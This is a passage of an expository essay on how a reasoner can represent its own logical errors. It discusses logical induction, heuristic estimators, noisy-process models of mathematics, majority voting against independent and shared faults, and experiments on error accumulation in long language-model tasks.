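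Michael Rescorla repaired the argument by having the bookmaker cancel the last bet if E turns out to be false, so the agent loses $8 in every case. Staffel and De Bona instead build on Pettigrew's principle that a reasoner's current credences must be a weighted average of the credences it might have later. They prove that a reasoner that violates this principle can be made to lose money in every personally possible world, including those it will later rule out. They also prove that a reasoner must superconditionalize if it satisfies the principle and its later credences fit with being certain of what it learned. A reasoner that knows it sometimes becomes certain of falsehoods therefore has a reason to superconditionalize even on those occasions.

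Staffel and De Bona worry that this result is too permissive. In their example, Bob wants to hang a swing for his children and calculates whether the tree is strong enough. The calculation is well within his abilities, but he makes a mistake and concludes that the swing is safe. Under the rule, he should accept this conclusion and everything that follows from it.

One way to defend the verdict is to compare Bob with a man who asks an expert whether his tree belongs to a species that can hold a swing, and gets the wrong answer because of a mix-up. The man is surely right to act on what the expert told him, and if rationality depends only on the agent's own perspective, Bob's case is no different. Another way is to treat the verdict as conditional. Someone who believes he is the pope should infer that he is Catholic, whether or not he should believe he is the pope. Similarly, the rule would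 cover what Bob should conclude *given* his answer, and other norms would cover whether he should have been certain of the answer.

The conditional reading seems better, because Bob had everything he needed to find his mistake and the man with the expert didn't. But on this reading the theory covers only what happens after an error. It also makes certainties permanent, as ordinary conditionalization does. If the logician who proved T ruled out every world in which T is false, the news about the coffee can't lower her credence. To respond to the news, she must never have been completely certain of her proof, but have treated it as a report that could be wrong. How often she should expect such reports to be wrong depends on experience, and logical induction offers an account of how to learn from that experience.

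### How logical induction works

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that each day publishes a price for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.

A deductive process is a program that supplies proved sentences. Each day it produces a finite list that contains everything on the previous day's list. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. One can also picture mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner's task is to assign probabilities to sentences well before their proofs arrive.

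The prices are tested by traders, which are strategies for buying and selling shares of sentences based on the prices up to and including today's. Only efficiently computable traders matter, meaning those whose running time on day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A trader's orders must also change gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so it would trade at every price. If the orders change gradually, then between a price at which the trader buys and a price at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither.

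Some shares may never pay out, because the process may never prove or refute the sentence. The definition therefore values a trader's holdings in every propositionally consistent world. Such a world assigns true or false to every sentence, consistently with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and assigns true to every sentence on the current list. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, and the process later proves "A or B" without ever proving either one. The shares cost $5 in total, and at least ten of them are worth $1 each in every remaining world, so the trader has gained at least $5.

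*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the worlds are needed. A market that paid out only when a proof appeared would price whether a sentence is *provable*. When shares are valued by worlds, the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1, and a sentence can have a price above 0 even if nobody can prove it.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all worlds consistent with each day's list. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. It would risk only what it spent before the proof appeared, and gain 50 cents a day after that. A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices meet the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market.

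Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion for any deductive process. Roughly, they combine the traders into one large trader that includes more of them each day, and set each day's prices so that the large trader has nothing to gain by trading.

The criterion is a weaker form of the sure-loss test, and a limited reasoner can pass it. A reasoner that sells a ticket on 8,633 to someone who knows the factors loses some money, but it can still pass because the loss is finite. It fails only if a fast program could find a strategy that would keep making money from it without limit.

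### What a logical inductor learns

In the limit, the prices are coherent. Each theorem's price approaches $1 and each contradiction's approaches $0. A program that waited for proofs could do this too, but an inductor also learns patterns before proofs are found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Nobody can prove this in general, but one can prove it for any particular input by running the program. Eventually, an inductor gives the claim about the *n*th input a high price by day *n*, even if running the program on that input takes vastly longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

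If there is no pattern to find, the inductor learns a frequency. For example, as long as no fast method can predict the distant digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "this digit is a 7".

The inductor's prices are also calibrated, with a qualification. Suppose it gives a price of about 80 cents to infinitely many sentences in a sequence that the process will eventually settle. If the share of these sentences that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%. The share may not approach a limit if the sentences tend to be true or false together. Garrabrant and colleagues describe clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where the truth of each whole cluster depends on whether one unpredictable digit is even. A price of 50 cents is right for every sentence, but if a cluster of a billion comes out true, most of the sentences so far will be true and the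 prices will look badly calibrated. A lasting fault in a calculator produces errors that are correlated in this way, since all its results may be wrong while the fault lasts.

Logical inductors also assign probabilities to their own future prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's current price for a sentence is close to the price it expects to give that sentence later. An inductor could satisfy this without trusting its later prices. For example, it could price a sentence at 50 cents while being certain that its later price will be $0 if the sentence is true and $1 if it is false. A further theorem, called self-trust, rules this out. Roughly, conditional on its later price for a sentence being above 80 cents, the inductor's current price for that sentence is at least about 80 cents.

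The theorem allows the inductor to consider its later price only with limited precision, because of sentences like "my later price for this sentence will be below 80 cents". If the inductor could suppose exactly that the price will be above 80 cents, the sentence would be false under that supposition. Even with this limit, the inductor has more self-trust than a consistent proof system can have. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong system that proves "if I prove a contradiction, it is true" is inconsistent.

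All these results describe what happens eventually and set no useful limit on how long the learning takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. An inductor may therefore assign an unreasonable probability to "8,633 is prime" on any particular day before a proof settles the question.

### A prover that is wrong one time in ten

Suppose a prover gives a verdict on an arithmetic claim each day. It is wrong one time in ten, and no fast program can detect a pattern in its mistakes. An inductor can treat these verdicts as reports or as theorems.

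If the prover's verdicts are treated as reports, the deductive process lists only the fact that the prover gave a certain verdict. A slower, fully reliable method later checks the claim itself and adds the result to the list. The inductor can then price a share that pays $1 if today's verdict is right. Suppose the prover is right nine times out of ten. If the price stayed at 80 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 10 cents on average. If it stayed at 97 cents, a trader could sell shares and gain 7 cents on average. (The traders would have to limit their bets so that a run of bad luck couldn't ruin them.) The price should therefore settle near 90 cents, as the result about frequencies implies. Strictly, the definitions require that a program could have generated the whole list, so the prover's errors must come from a computable source, however unpredictable it is.

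The example about π already contains a prover of this kind. A program that outputs "this is not a 7" for each distant digit is guessing, and it is wrong about one time in ten. Another prover might compute each digit and make a mistake one time in ten. The inductor would assign the same probability to the verdicts of both, which supports the claim that a theory of logical uncertainty can cover errors without treating them separately.

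The market also deals with two problems with the instrument view. The first was its use of an overall success rate. If the inductor priced all the sober reasoner's verdicts at 97 cents, a trader could make money by selling shares only in the "prime" verdicts. The prices should settle near 93 cents for "prime" and 99.6 cents for "composite". The second problem was deciding which past cases to count. In the market, if a fast program can pick out a class of cases in which the verdicts have a different success rate, some trader profits until the prices reflect that rate.

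This works even for the program whose list of primes lacks 89. Its mistakes have a pattern, since every number it wrongly classifies as prime is a multiple of 89. A trader can divide by 89, so an inductor that is given enough of these verdicts and their corrections will learn to give them a price near 0. But it may need many more cases than the four below 9,409.

Suppose instead that the prover's verdicts enter the deductive process as theorems, and the prover outputs that 8,633 is prime. That sentence goes on the list of theorems, and every world still under consideration must make it true, so traders who bought shares in it appear to have won. Each day's list contains everything on the previous one, so nobody can remove the sentence later. Now suppose the process also proves that 8,633 is 89 × 97, and that if it is 89 × 97, it is not prime. No world consistent with the rules for "if" and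 "not" can make all three sentences true, so no consistent worlds are left.

Exploitation is defined in terms of a trader's net worth on every day and in every world consistent with that day's list. From this day on there are no such worlds, so only the finitely many earlier days count. A trader holds finitely many shares on each of those days, so its possible gains are limited, and no trader can exploit the market, whatever the prices are. Even a reasoner that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 3 cents forever would meet the criterion. The theorem that an inductor exists for any deductive process remains true, but it no longer shows that good reasoning is possible.

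Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this case from their results on calibration, learned frequencies and self-trust by assuming that the underlying theory is consistent. Their result about trusting the deductive process also assumes consistency. If the process is consistent, an inductor learns to expect that the process will produce no contradiction within any length of time that a program can specify. There is no corresponding guarantee that an inductor will notice an unreliable process before the first contradiction.

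A prover that errs independently on 10% of theorems has a 12% chance of getting through 20 theorems without a mistake, and about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50. Running it several times and taking a vote could lower the error rate, but as long as some errors remain, this only delays the first false theorem. It is safer to list the prover's verdicts as reports rather than as theorems, but the inductor then needs a separate, error-free way to check them.

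### The inductor's own calculations

These results also assume that the inductor computes its own prices correctly. The theorems are about a mathematical sequence of prices. A sentence about the inductor's own prices refers to them through its source code, so it is about what the program outputs when it runs as written. If a failing memory chip turns a price of 90 cents into 10 cents, the sentence still refers to the 90-cent price. The inductor may assign accurate probabilities to sentences about that output while the machine displays something else. Self-trust therefore applies to the program's later prices and not to the hardware that computes them.

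A machine that keeps making such mistakes may not be a logical inductor at all. Suppose a fault lowers the price of "1 + 1 = 2" to 50 cents on infinitely many days after the proof has appeared. A trader that buys a share each time gains 50 cents without risk, so its total gains are unbounded. The displayed prices then fail the logical induction criterion, and the theorems about logical inductors don't apply to them. A fault that affects only finitely many days does not make the prices fail the criterion.

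An inductor could still learn about its hardware from reports, as it does with the prover. The process could list what the machine displayed each day, and a reliable check could list what the program should have displayed. The inductor might learn that the two differ one time in ten. But it would express this opinion as a probability, which the same machine has to calculate and display.

### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

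The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to estimate how neural networks will behave, has looked for a more direct requirement. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* studies a hypothetical program that estimates a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments it receives. ARC compares this program to a proof checker because the program only works out what those arguments support and doesn't look for others.

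Suppose a program must estimate the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the twenty whole numbers from 101 to 120. Without any calculation, its best estimate of each digit is 4.5, so its best estimate of the sum is 90. If a calculation shows that the digit for 101 is 5, the program's estimate should rise to 90.5. If it then learns that the digit for 102 is 4, its estimate should return to 90.

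ARC proposes that such an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The estimate of 90 will probably be wrong, and with twenty unpredictable digits a typical error is about 13. But if the estimator could predict that 90 was more likely to be too low than too high, it should already have raised the estimate. In ARC's simplest version of this principle, the estimator's estimate of what it would estimate with more arguments should equal its present estimate. For instance, if its estimate is 90.5 after seeing the digit for 101, it should expect its estimate after seeing the digit for 102 to be 90.5 as well. In a stronger version, called error orthogonality, the estimator should expect no relationship between its errors and the other estimates it makes.

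The principle gives the right result for the sober reasoner. If that reasoner gave every "prime" verdict a credence of 1, it could predict that its credences were too high, because it misses factors more often than it invents them. With a credence of 0.93, it can no longer predict this, because the credence is too low by 0.07 in 93% of such cases and too high by 0.93 in the other 7%, so the errors average to zero.

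However, the errors ARC has in mind come from missing information. Its estimator is supposed to handle the arguments correctly, just as a proof checker is supposed to check proofs correctly. The principle can also hold for an estimator with bad judgment, because what counts as predictable depends on the estimator's own judgment. ARC therefore tried an objective version, which requires the errors to average zero over some range of problems. It tested this version on estimating the expected product of several related random variables and the permanent of a matrix (a sum of products of its entries). In both cases, it ran into obstacles even with a small and simple set of arguments. ARC rejected the objective version and leaves open how to state the principle precisely.

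### Learning from mistakes

One could object that ignorance and error still call for different treatment, since a reasoner that hasn't finished needs more time and one that has made a mistake needs correction. Defenders of the logical-uncertainty view reply that a reasoner can learn to avoid logical mistakes the way it learns anything else. Suppose it has measured two sides of a right-angled triangle, and a bookmaker offers bets on the length of the third, which the two measurements determine. If the bookmaker has done the calculation and the reasoner hasn't, the reasoner may have been irrational, or the bookmaker may just have inside information.

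On this view, a reasoner that keeps losing money to the same bookmaker should stop betting with him, and it makes no important difference whether he knows more about horses or more about geometry. The classical theory rules out every sure loss, but a learner gets the weaker guarantee that any one efficient strategy can take only a limited amount of money from it. Rules of logic that the reasoner already knows are like lessons it has learned, because they let it turn down some bets without losing first.

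This is a good reply for mistakes that recur and that someone eventually corrects. A reasoner that often misses large factors, and learns of each miss, can become less confident in its "prime" verdicts without knowing whether tiredness, a bug or a poor method caused the misses. The reply is weaker for Bob, who calculates the strength of one tree once and may first learn of a mistake when a branch breaks. He could draw on his record with other calculations, but the theorems don't establish how soon a record becomes good enough to rely on. The reply also depends on the reasoner responding properly to its losses. If the fault is in the step that turns losses into new credences, the reasoner can keep losing and never adjust.

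## The view that the reasoner is a noisy process

A reasoner whose way of revising credences is faulty may repeat a mistake no matter how often it loses money. Some researchers therefore attribute the error to the reasoner rather than to its opinions. They model reasoning as a physical process that answers a question one way with some probability and a different way otherwise. In this model, the reasoner that misses the factor 89 in one run out of fifty answers "composite" for 8,633 with probability 0.98 and "prime" with probability 0.02.

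These figures are probabilities of the reasoner's outputs, not its credences. On each run, the reasoner may be completely sure of whatever answer it reaches. The figures are consistent with the probability axioms because a device's output is contingent. A coherent observer can be certain that 8,633 is composite and still assign probability 0.02 to the reasoner's next answer being "prime".

### Mathematics as a random process

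In *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, Wolpert and Kinney (2020) apply this idea to all of mathematics. They start from the fact that mathematicians are physical systems and can make a mistake at any step. Even Henri Poincaré wrote that he was "absolutely incapable of adding without mistakes". A community of mathematicians is also a fallible reasoner, and they argue that any future community of machines would be too.

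Their model is a computer that takes random steps and keeps two lists, one of the questions mathematicians are working on and one of the claims they accept. Each claim pairs a question with an answer. In each round, the computer adds some questions, tries to answer them, and moves the ones it has answered to the list of claims. It may also delete a claim, though a realistic model of mathematicians would almost never do so.

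Wolpert and Kinney (2022), in *A Stochastic Model of Mathematics and Science*, replace the computer with something more general. A stochastic mathematical system is any random process that produces a finite list of question-and-answer pairs at each step. From such a process one can calculate how likely it is to give the answer v to a question q, given that its list also contains a certain set of claims C:

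P(v | q, C) = P((q, v), C) / P(q, C)

The numerator is the probability that the list contains both C and the answer v to q. The denominator is the probability that it contains C and any answer to q.

The definition covers both slips and bugs. Wolpert and Kinney call a response "sure" when one answer has probability 1. The program whose list of primes lacks 89 gives a sure but wrong response to 8,633. How much a process varies from run to run is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

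Wolpert and Kinney suggest reading these probabilities as the beliefs a mathematician has before she considers a question. That reading doesn't fit the reasoner that slips, which may never have a credence of 0.02 in anything. But their framework also lets an answer be a probability. A computer scientist may refuse to say whether P = NP, yet readily say how probable it is. A process of this kind can therefore output credences, which can vary from run to run like any other output.

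### Calibration against the long run

To judge such a process, Wolpert and Kinney compare it with an oracle, a second process that determines which answers are correct. They suggest thinking of the oracle as the community of all mathematicians in the infinitely long run. The reasoner has to say how probable each possible answer from the oracle is. It is calibrated on a question if its statements are close enough to the oracle's actual probabilities on average:

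Σ P(v | q, C) × D(v, oracle) ≤ ε

The sum runs over everything the reasoner might state. D measures how far the probabilities stated in v are from the oracle's, given the same claims C, and ε is the permitted error. This differs from calibration in the usual sense, which compares credences with how often claims held at those credences are true.

The average covers everything the reasoner might state, so random certainty increases the error. Take an oracle that always answers "composite" for 8,633, and let D be the squared error in the probability of "prime". One reasoner states a probability of 0.02 for "prime" on every run, so its average error is 0.02², or 0.0004. Another states 0 on 98% of its runs and 1 on the other 2%, so its average error is 0.02. Both give "prime" an average probability of 2%, but the second is fifty times further from calibration. This seems right, because someone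 who consults the second reasoner once may be told with certainty that 8,633 is prime.

The choice of oracle is more contentious. If mathematicians never settle a question and 70% of them go on answering "yes", Wolpert and Kinney would accept "yes, with probability 0.7" as the best answer. They take seriously the possibility that mathematics itself is random, but few people would accept that the factors of 8,633 are random. A community can also share an error. If every future mathematician relied on tables of primes that omitted 89, a reasoner calibrated to their answers would call 8,633 prime. Using arithmetic itself as the oracle avoids both problems. The definition allows this because it works for any oracle that never takes back an answer.

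### Why several proofs should raise confidence

Mathematicians usually trust a theorem more when several different arguments support it. These arguments can't make a coherent agent more confident, because its credence in the theorem is 1 before it sees any of them. Wolpert and Kinney can explain why mathematicians' trust increases, because the probabilities in their account describe what mathematicians will conclude and can lie between 0 and 1.

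Let T be the claim that a sentence is a theorem, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be lines of argument, each consisting of several claims. By Bayes' theorem, each new line changes the odds of T as follows:

new odds of T = old odds of T × P(cᵢ | T, earlier lines) / P(cᵢ | not-T, earlier lines)

If mathematicians are more likely to accept each line when T is true than when it is false, even given the earlier lines, then every likelihood ratio is above 1 and each accepted line raises the odds of T. Starting from even odds, three accepted lines with a ratio of 3 each raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96.

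The 2020 paper mistakenly states that the ratio for a line equals the odds of T before that line. An argument with no bearing on T has a ratio of 1, even if the odds of T were already 9 to 1. The error doesn't affect the rest of the derivation, which doesn't use that equation. In a footnote, Wolpert and Kinney say that, like all authors, they believe their reasoning is correct, but they admit that it might not be.

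This derivation assumes that present-day mathematicians assign the same probabilities as the far-future community. The 2022 paper drops that assumption, because a deluded mathematician who claims that 1 + 1 = 3 could also find that each of his arguments strengthens the others. It instead requires that each line raise the mathematician's predicted probability for an answer, both alone and when added to the earlier lines, and that the mathematician be calibrated with the oracle throughout. If ε is small enough, each line then raises the oracle's probability for that answer too.

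The theorem assumes that a further proof will raise a mathematician's confidence, and shows that the oracle's confidence then rises too if the two are close enough. The smaller the rise, the closer they must be. If a fourth proof raises the mathematician's figure from 0.990 to 0.991, predictions that may be off by 0.01 don't guarantee that the oracle's figure rises. The assumption that each proof adds confidence fails when all the proofs share a fault.

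### An algorithm's answer as evidence

A randomized algorithm bases some of its steps on the equivalent of coin tosses. Some of these algorithms are designed to run faster by allowing a small chance of error. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, ask what someone learns when such an algorithm answers "Yes".

Their main example is a test for primes by the computer scientist Michael Rabin. To test a number n, Alice picks a random smaller number a and does a quick calculation with it. The algorithm outputs "Yes, it is prime" unless the calculation proves that n is composite, so it always gives this output when n is prime. When n is composite, at least half of the possible choices of a produce a proof, so the algorithm outputs "Yes, it is prime" at most half the time.

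Halpern and Pucella describe an algorithm by two numbers. It is (α, β)-reliable for a claim if it answers "Yes" with probability at least α when the claim is true and at most β when the claim is false. Rabin's test is (1, 1/2)-reliable for "n is prime". They then define the weight of evidence that an answer gives to a claim as the probability of that answer if the claim is true, divided by the sum of its probabilities if the claim is true and if it is false. A "Yes" therefore has a weight of at least

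α / (α + β)

For one round of Rabin's test, this is 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. For the sober reasoner's "prime" verdicts, with α = 0.995 and β = 0.05, it is about 0.95.

The weight is the credence someone would reach from a prior of one half. Someone with a different prior has to combine it with the weight. With a prior of 0.41 that 8,633 is prime, a weight of 2/3 gives 0.58 and a weight of 0.95 gives 0.93, just as in the instrument method. A claim with a low prior can therefore remain improbable even after a highly reliable "Yes". Halpern and Pucella calculate that a "Yes" from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm raises the credence to at least 0.9 if the prior was at least 0.01, but only to about 0.001 if the prior was one in a million.

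Often there is no single error rate to put into the formula. Halpern and Pucella imagine a robot that has to determine whether a wall is within 10 units, using a distance sensor that reads one unit too low a quarter of the time and one unit too high another quarter. If the wall is 11 units away, the sensor wrongly indicates "Yes" a quarter of the time, but it never does so if the wall is 12 or more units away. A "Yes" therefore has a weight between 3/4 and 1, depending on where the wall is, and the robot can be sure only that the weight is at least 3/4.

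Rabin's test has the same feature. The version now in common use, the Miller–Rabin test, starts by dividing n − 1 by 2 until the result is an odd number, d. For n = 8,633, n − 1 is 8,632 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 1,079, so d is 1,079. The test then raises a to the power d and squares the result repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. With three factors of 2, as here, if n were prime, either the first remainder would be 1 or n − 1 would appear among the first three. Any other pattern proves that n is composite.

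A composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices of a, and most composites pass for a much smaller share. For 8,633, only 22 of the 8,632 choices let it pass, so about one round in 392 wrongly labels it prime. The standard way to calculate that figure uses the factors 89 and 97, so a reasoner who doesn't know whether 8,633 is prime has to use the bound of a quarter.

### How errors accumulate

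An argument fails if any necessary step fails. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich works on proofs that run to scores of pages, in which one wrong minus sign can ruin the result. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) calculates that if each step of a 1,000-step argument is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

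The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a reasoner can complete with an even chance of making no mistake is about

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent and each step is correct with 99% probability, a reasoner has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many steps.

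One can also repair errors by repeating the work. Suppose three runs each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability 0.1, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong if exactly two runs err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five runs would cut it to about 0.9%.

Voting on each step helps far more than voting on the final answer. In Kontorovich's chain, three votes per step reduce the error per step from 1% to about 0.03%, which raises the chance of completing all 1,000 steps correctly from 0.004% to about 74%. With five votes per step, the chance is about 99%. Running the whole chain three times and comparing the final answers would hardly help, because almost every run would contain a mistake.

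### Shared faults

These figures assume independent errors. If there is also a 2% chance of a fault that makes every run wrong, such as a misread question or a damaged table of primes, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.028, or about 4.7%. With five runs the probability is about 2.8%, and adding more runs cannot bring it below 2%.

A shared fault also changes how strongly agreement supports an answer. The table gives the probability that a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question is right when the reasoner started with a credence of one half.

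| Runs that all agree | Independent errors of 10% only | With a 2% shared fault as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 94% |
| 20 | practically 100% | 86% |
| 40 | practically 100% | 42% |

In the last column, the probability peaks at three runs and then falls. Without the shared fault, a reasoner that errs one time in ten should occasionally contradict itself, so it gets 40 right answers in a row only about 1.5% of the time. The shared fault produces 40 identical wrong answers 2% of the time, so 40 identical answers are slightly stronger evidence of the fault than of a correct answer.

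Wolpert and Kinney's assumption fails here, since the fourth agreeing run lowers the probability instead of raising it. Their result holds for proofs that approach a theorem in different ways, where one misunderstanding is unlikely to spoil them all. It doesn't justify trusting a theorem more when many people have read the same proof and overlooked the same gap.

### When the voter makes mistakes too

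Something has to count the votes, and it can also fail. John von Neumann studied this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). Let each of three inputs be wrong independently with probability η, and let the voter reverse the majority's answer with probability ε. The output is then wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

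The last bracket is the chance that the majority is wrong. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. If three such outputs, from separate runs and separate voters, go into another voter, the rate falls to about 1.4%. Further layers bring it down to about 1.03%, where it stays. It can't fall below 1%, because the last voter errs that often.

Voting helps only if ε is below 1/6. To see why, consider inputs that are only slightly better than coin flips, with η a little below one half. A perfect three-way vote multiplies their small advantage by 3/2, and the voter's own errors then multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 3/2 × (1 − 2ε) > 1, which requires ε < 1/6. If the voter errs 20% of the time, inputs that are wrong 10% of the time give an output that is wrong 22% of the time. The next layer is wrong 27% of the time, and the error rate approaches 50% with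 further layers.

Von Neumann's result shows that, below the threshold, unreliable parts can keep information much safer than a chain of single parts would. But each layer needs three times as many inputs as outputs, so four layers require 81 separate runs for one answer. The errors must also be independent, so the scheme does not protect against a design fault shared by every voter.

In the Miller–Rabin primality test, an error rate the user chooses combines with one inherited from the machine. A composite number passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so the user can make the bound on the error rate as small as she likes by adding rounds with fresh random choices. The bound is about one in 10¹⁵ after 25 rounds and below one in 10³⁰ after 50. But these figures hold only if the machine carries out the test correctly. If a hardware fault produces a wrong verdict once in 10¹² tests,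 going from 25 rounds to 50 barely changes the total error rate, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the machine. A faulty source of random numbers would be worse. If it always returned 1, every composite number would pass every round, since all powers of 1 are 1. Adding rounds can't reveal this fault, but repeating the test on a second machine with its own source of random numbers probably would.

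### Two experiments with language models

Language models, which generate text one piece at a time, are convenient for testing these ideas because researchers can run them thousands of times and control their input exactly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked why models that solve hard problems fail at long, simple ones. They separated execution (carrying out a plan) from making the plan and from having the necessary knowledge.

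They gave each model a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This gave the model the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words), so it only had to carry out the steps. The five largest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69.

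The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. Even when the record was fully correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they put more errors into the record. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

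So the errors in this experiment were not independent, and a mistake helped cause later mistakes as well as indicating an unreliable reasoner. This matters for any process that is supposed to recover from a mistake. It does not affect the calculation for a chain in which any mistake is fatal, because self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, and could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. In these 2025 tests, GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

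Sinha and colleagues also combined the outputs of parallel runs, but this did not match the gain from using a larger model. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had more success by voting at every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave the model the method and asked for one move at a time from the current position. They repeated each request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

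Such a small lead can be enough because the chance that a wrong answer wins falls exponentially as the required lead grows. Suppose each vote is wrong 1% of the time, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins a sequence of votes by k, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins by k, and that sequence is less likely by a factor of 99ᵏ. With a required lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in 970,000 steps, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake is about 34%. With a lead of four, it is about 99%.

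Asking for one move at a time also keeps a long record of earlier mistakes out of the model's context, which removes the cause of self-conditioning. It doesn't remove shared faults. If the model chose the wrong move more than half the time in some position, voting would make the mistake more likely. A million correct moves suggest that this puzzle had no such position, but its moves all follow one simple rule. A proof has many kinds of steps, so success here is weak evidence that none of them would have this problem.

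### From a description to a belief

An engineer can use all of these results. She can choose the number of rounds, place a vote after every step and buy a second machine, and these repairs will work even if the program does not estimate its own reliability. But a program or person that has just finished a calculation has one answer and must decide how far to believe it. The main objection to modelling the reasoner as a noisy process is that the model describes the reasoner from outside and leaves this decision open.

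Halpern and Pucella run into the difficulty when Alice knows which number she is testing. Like the probability axioms, the usual models of knowledge then treat her as already knowing whether it is prime, so she can learn nothing from the test. Halpern and Pucella therefore add worlds that violate arithmetic, as Staffel and De Bona do, which brings the weight of a "Yes" back to at least 2/3. But Halpern and Pucella assign these worlds no probabilities, because they prefer not to assume a prior for whether n is prime. Their measure gives Alice only the strength of her evidence. She must supply the prior herself to get a credence, or ask how high it would have to be before she was willing to act.

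Wolpert and Kinney's standard doesn't settle the matter either, because a mathematician can't consult the far-future community to find out whether she is calibrated with it. They also define a property called honesty, which doesn't refer to an oracle. A system is honest if it gives each possible answer with the probability it previously stated for that answer. This is too weak, since the deluded mathematician can be honest in this sense.

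Calibration in the usual sense is easier to check, but a reasoner can achieve it without trying to work out the answers. *Experts Don't Cheat*, a 2024 paper on training models to recognize what they don't know, notes that always stating the fraction of logical statements that are true gives nearly calibrated predictions. Similarly, a reasoner that gives a credence of 0.41 that a number is prime, for every number near 8,633 that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide, will be close to calibrated over those numbers even if it never tries another division.

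Kontorovich describes the same gap from a reader's side. He imagines a machine that writes 100 mathematical papers a day, 99 of them correct. The reader knows the error rate exactly but doesn't know which paper is wrong, so he would have to check them all. Kontorovich says he would not rely on such a machine, even if 99.999% of its papers were correct. That seems too strict for someone who needs a single result and can accept a small risk, but it is reasonable for someone who builds on many results, because if an argument uses 100 theorems, each 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 37%. Kontorovich would much rather have ten papers a year with proofs that a computer program has checked line by line. The program identifies the step that fails, which the error rate doesn't show, although the reader must still make sure that the formal statement means what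 he thinks it means.

Defenders of these models can reply that the models are meant to supply error rates, which the reasoner can use to treat its conclusion like an instrument reading. This is reasonable when someone else has measured the rates. A reasoner that has to estimate them alone can only observe its own behaviour, and it can't detect a fault that way if every run shares it.

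## Can one probability function represent its owner's errors?

The natural place for a reasoner to represent good estimates of its own error rates is its probability function, the assignment of credences that contains all its other opinions. Whether the estimates can be represented there depends on which of three things the reasoner doubts: another machine or one of its own earlier runs, a credence it holds now, or the calculation it is using to reach a new credence.

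### Other machines and earlier runs

A coherent reasoner can be unsure about one of its own finished runs, just as it can about any other past event in the world. Suppose a log shows that the reasoner tested a number last Tuesday and called it prime, but the log omits the number. The reasoner can give a credence of 0.07 to the verdict being wrong, as it could for another machine's verdict. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) likewise counts a person's past and future selves among her advisors, whose opinions should guide her without having full authority.

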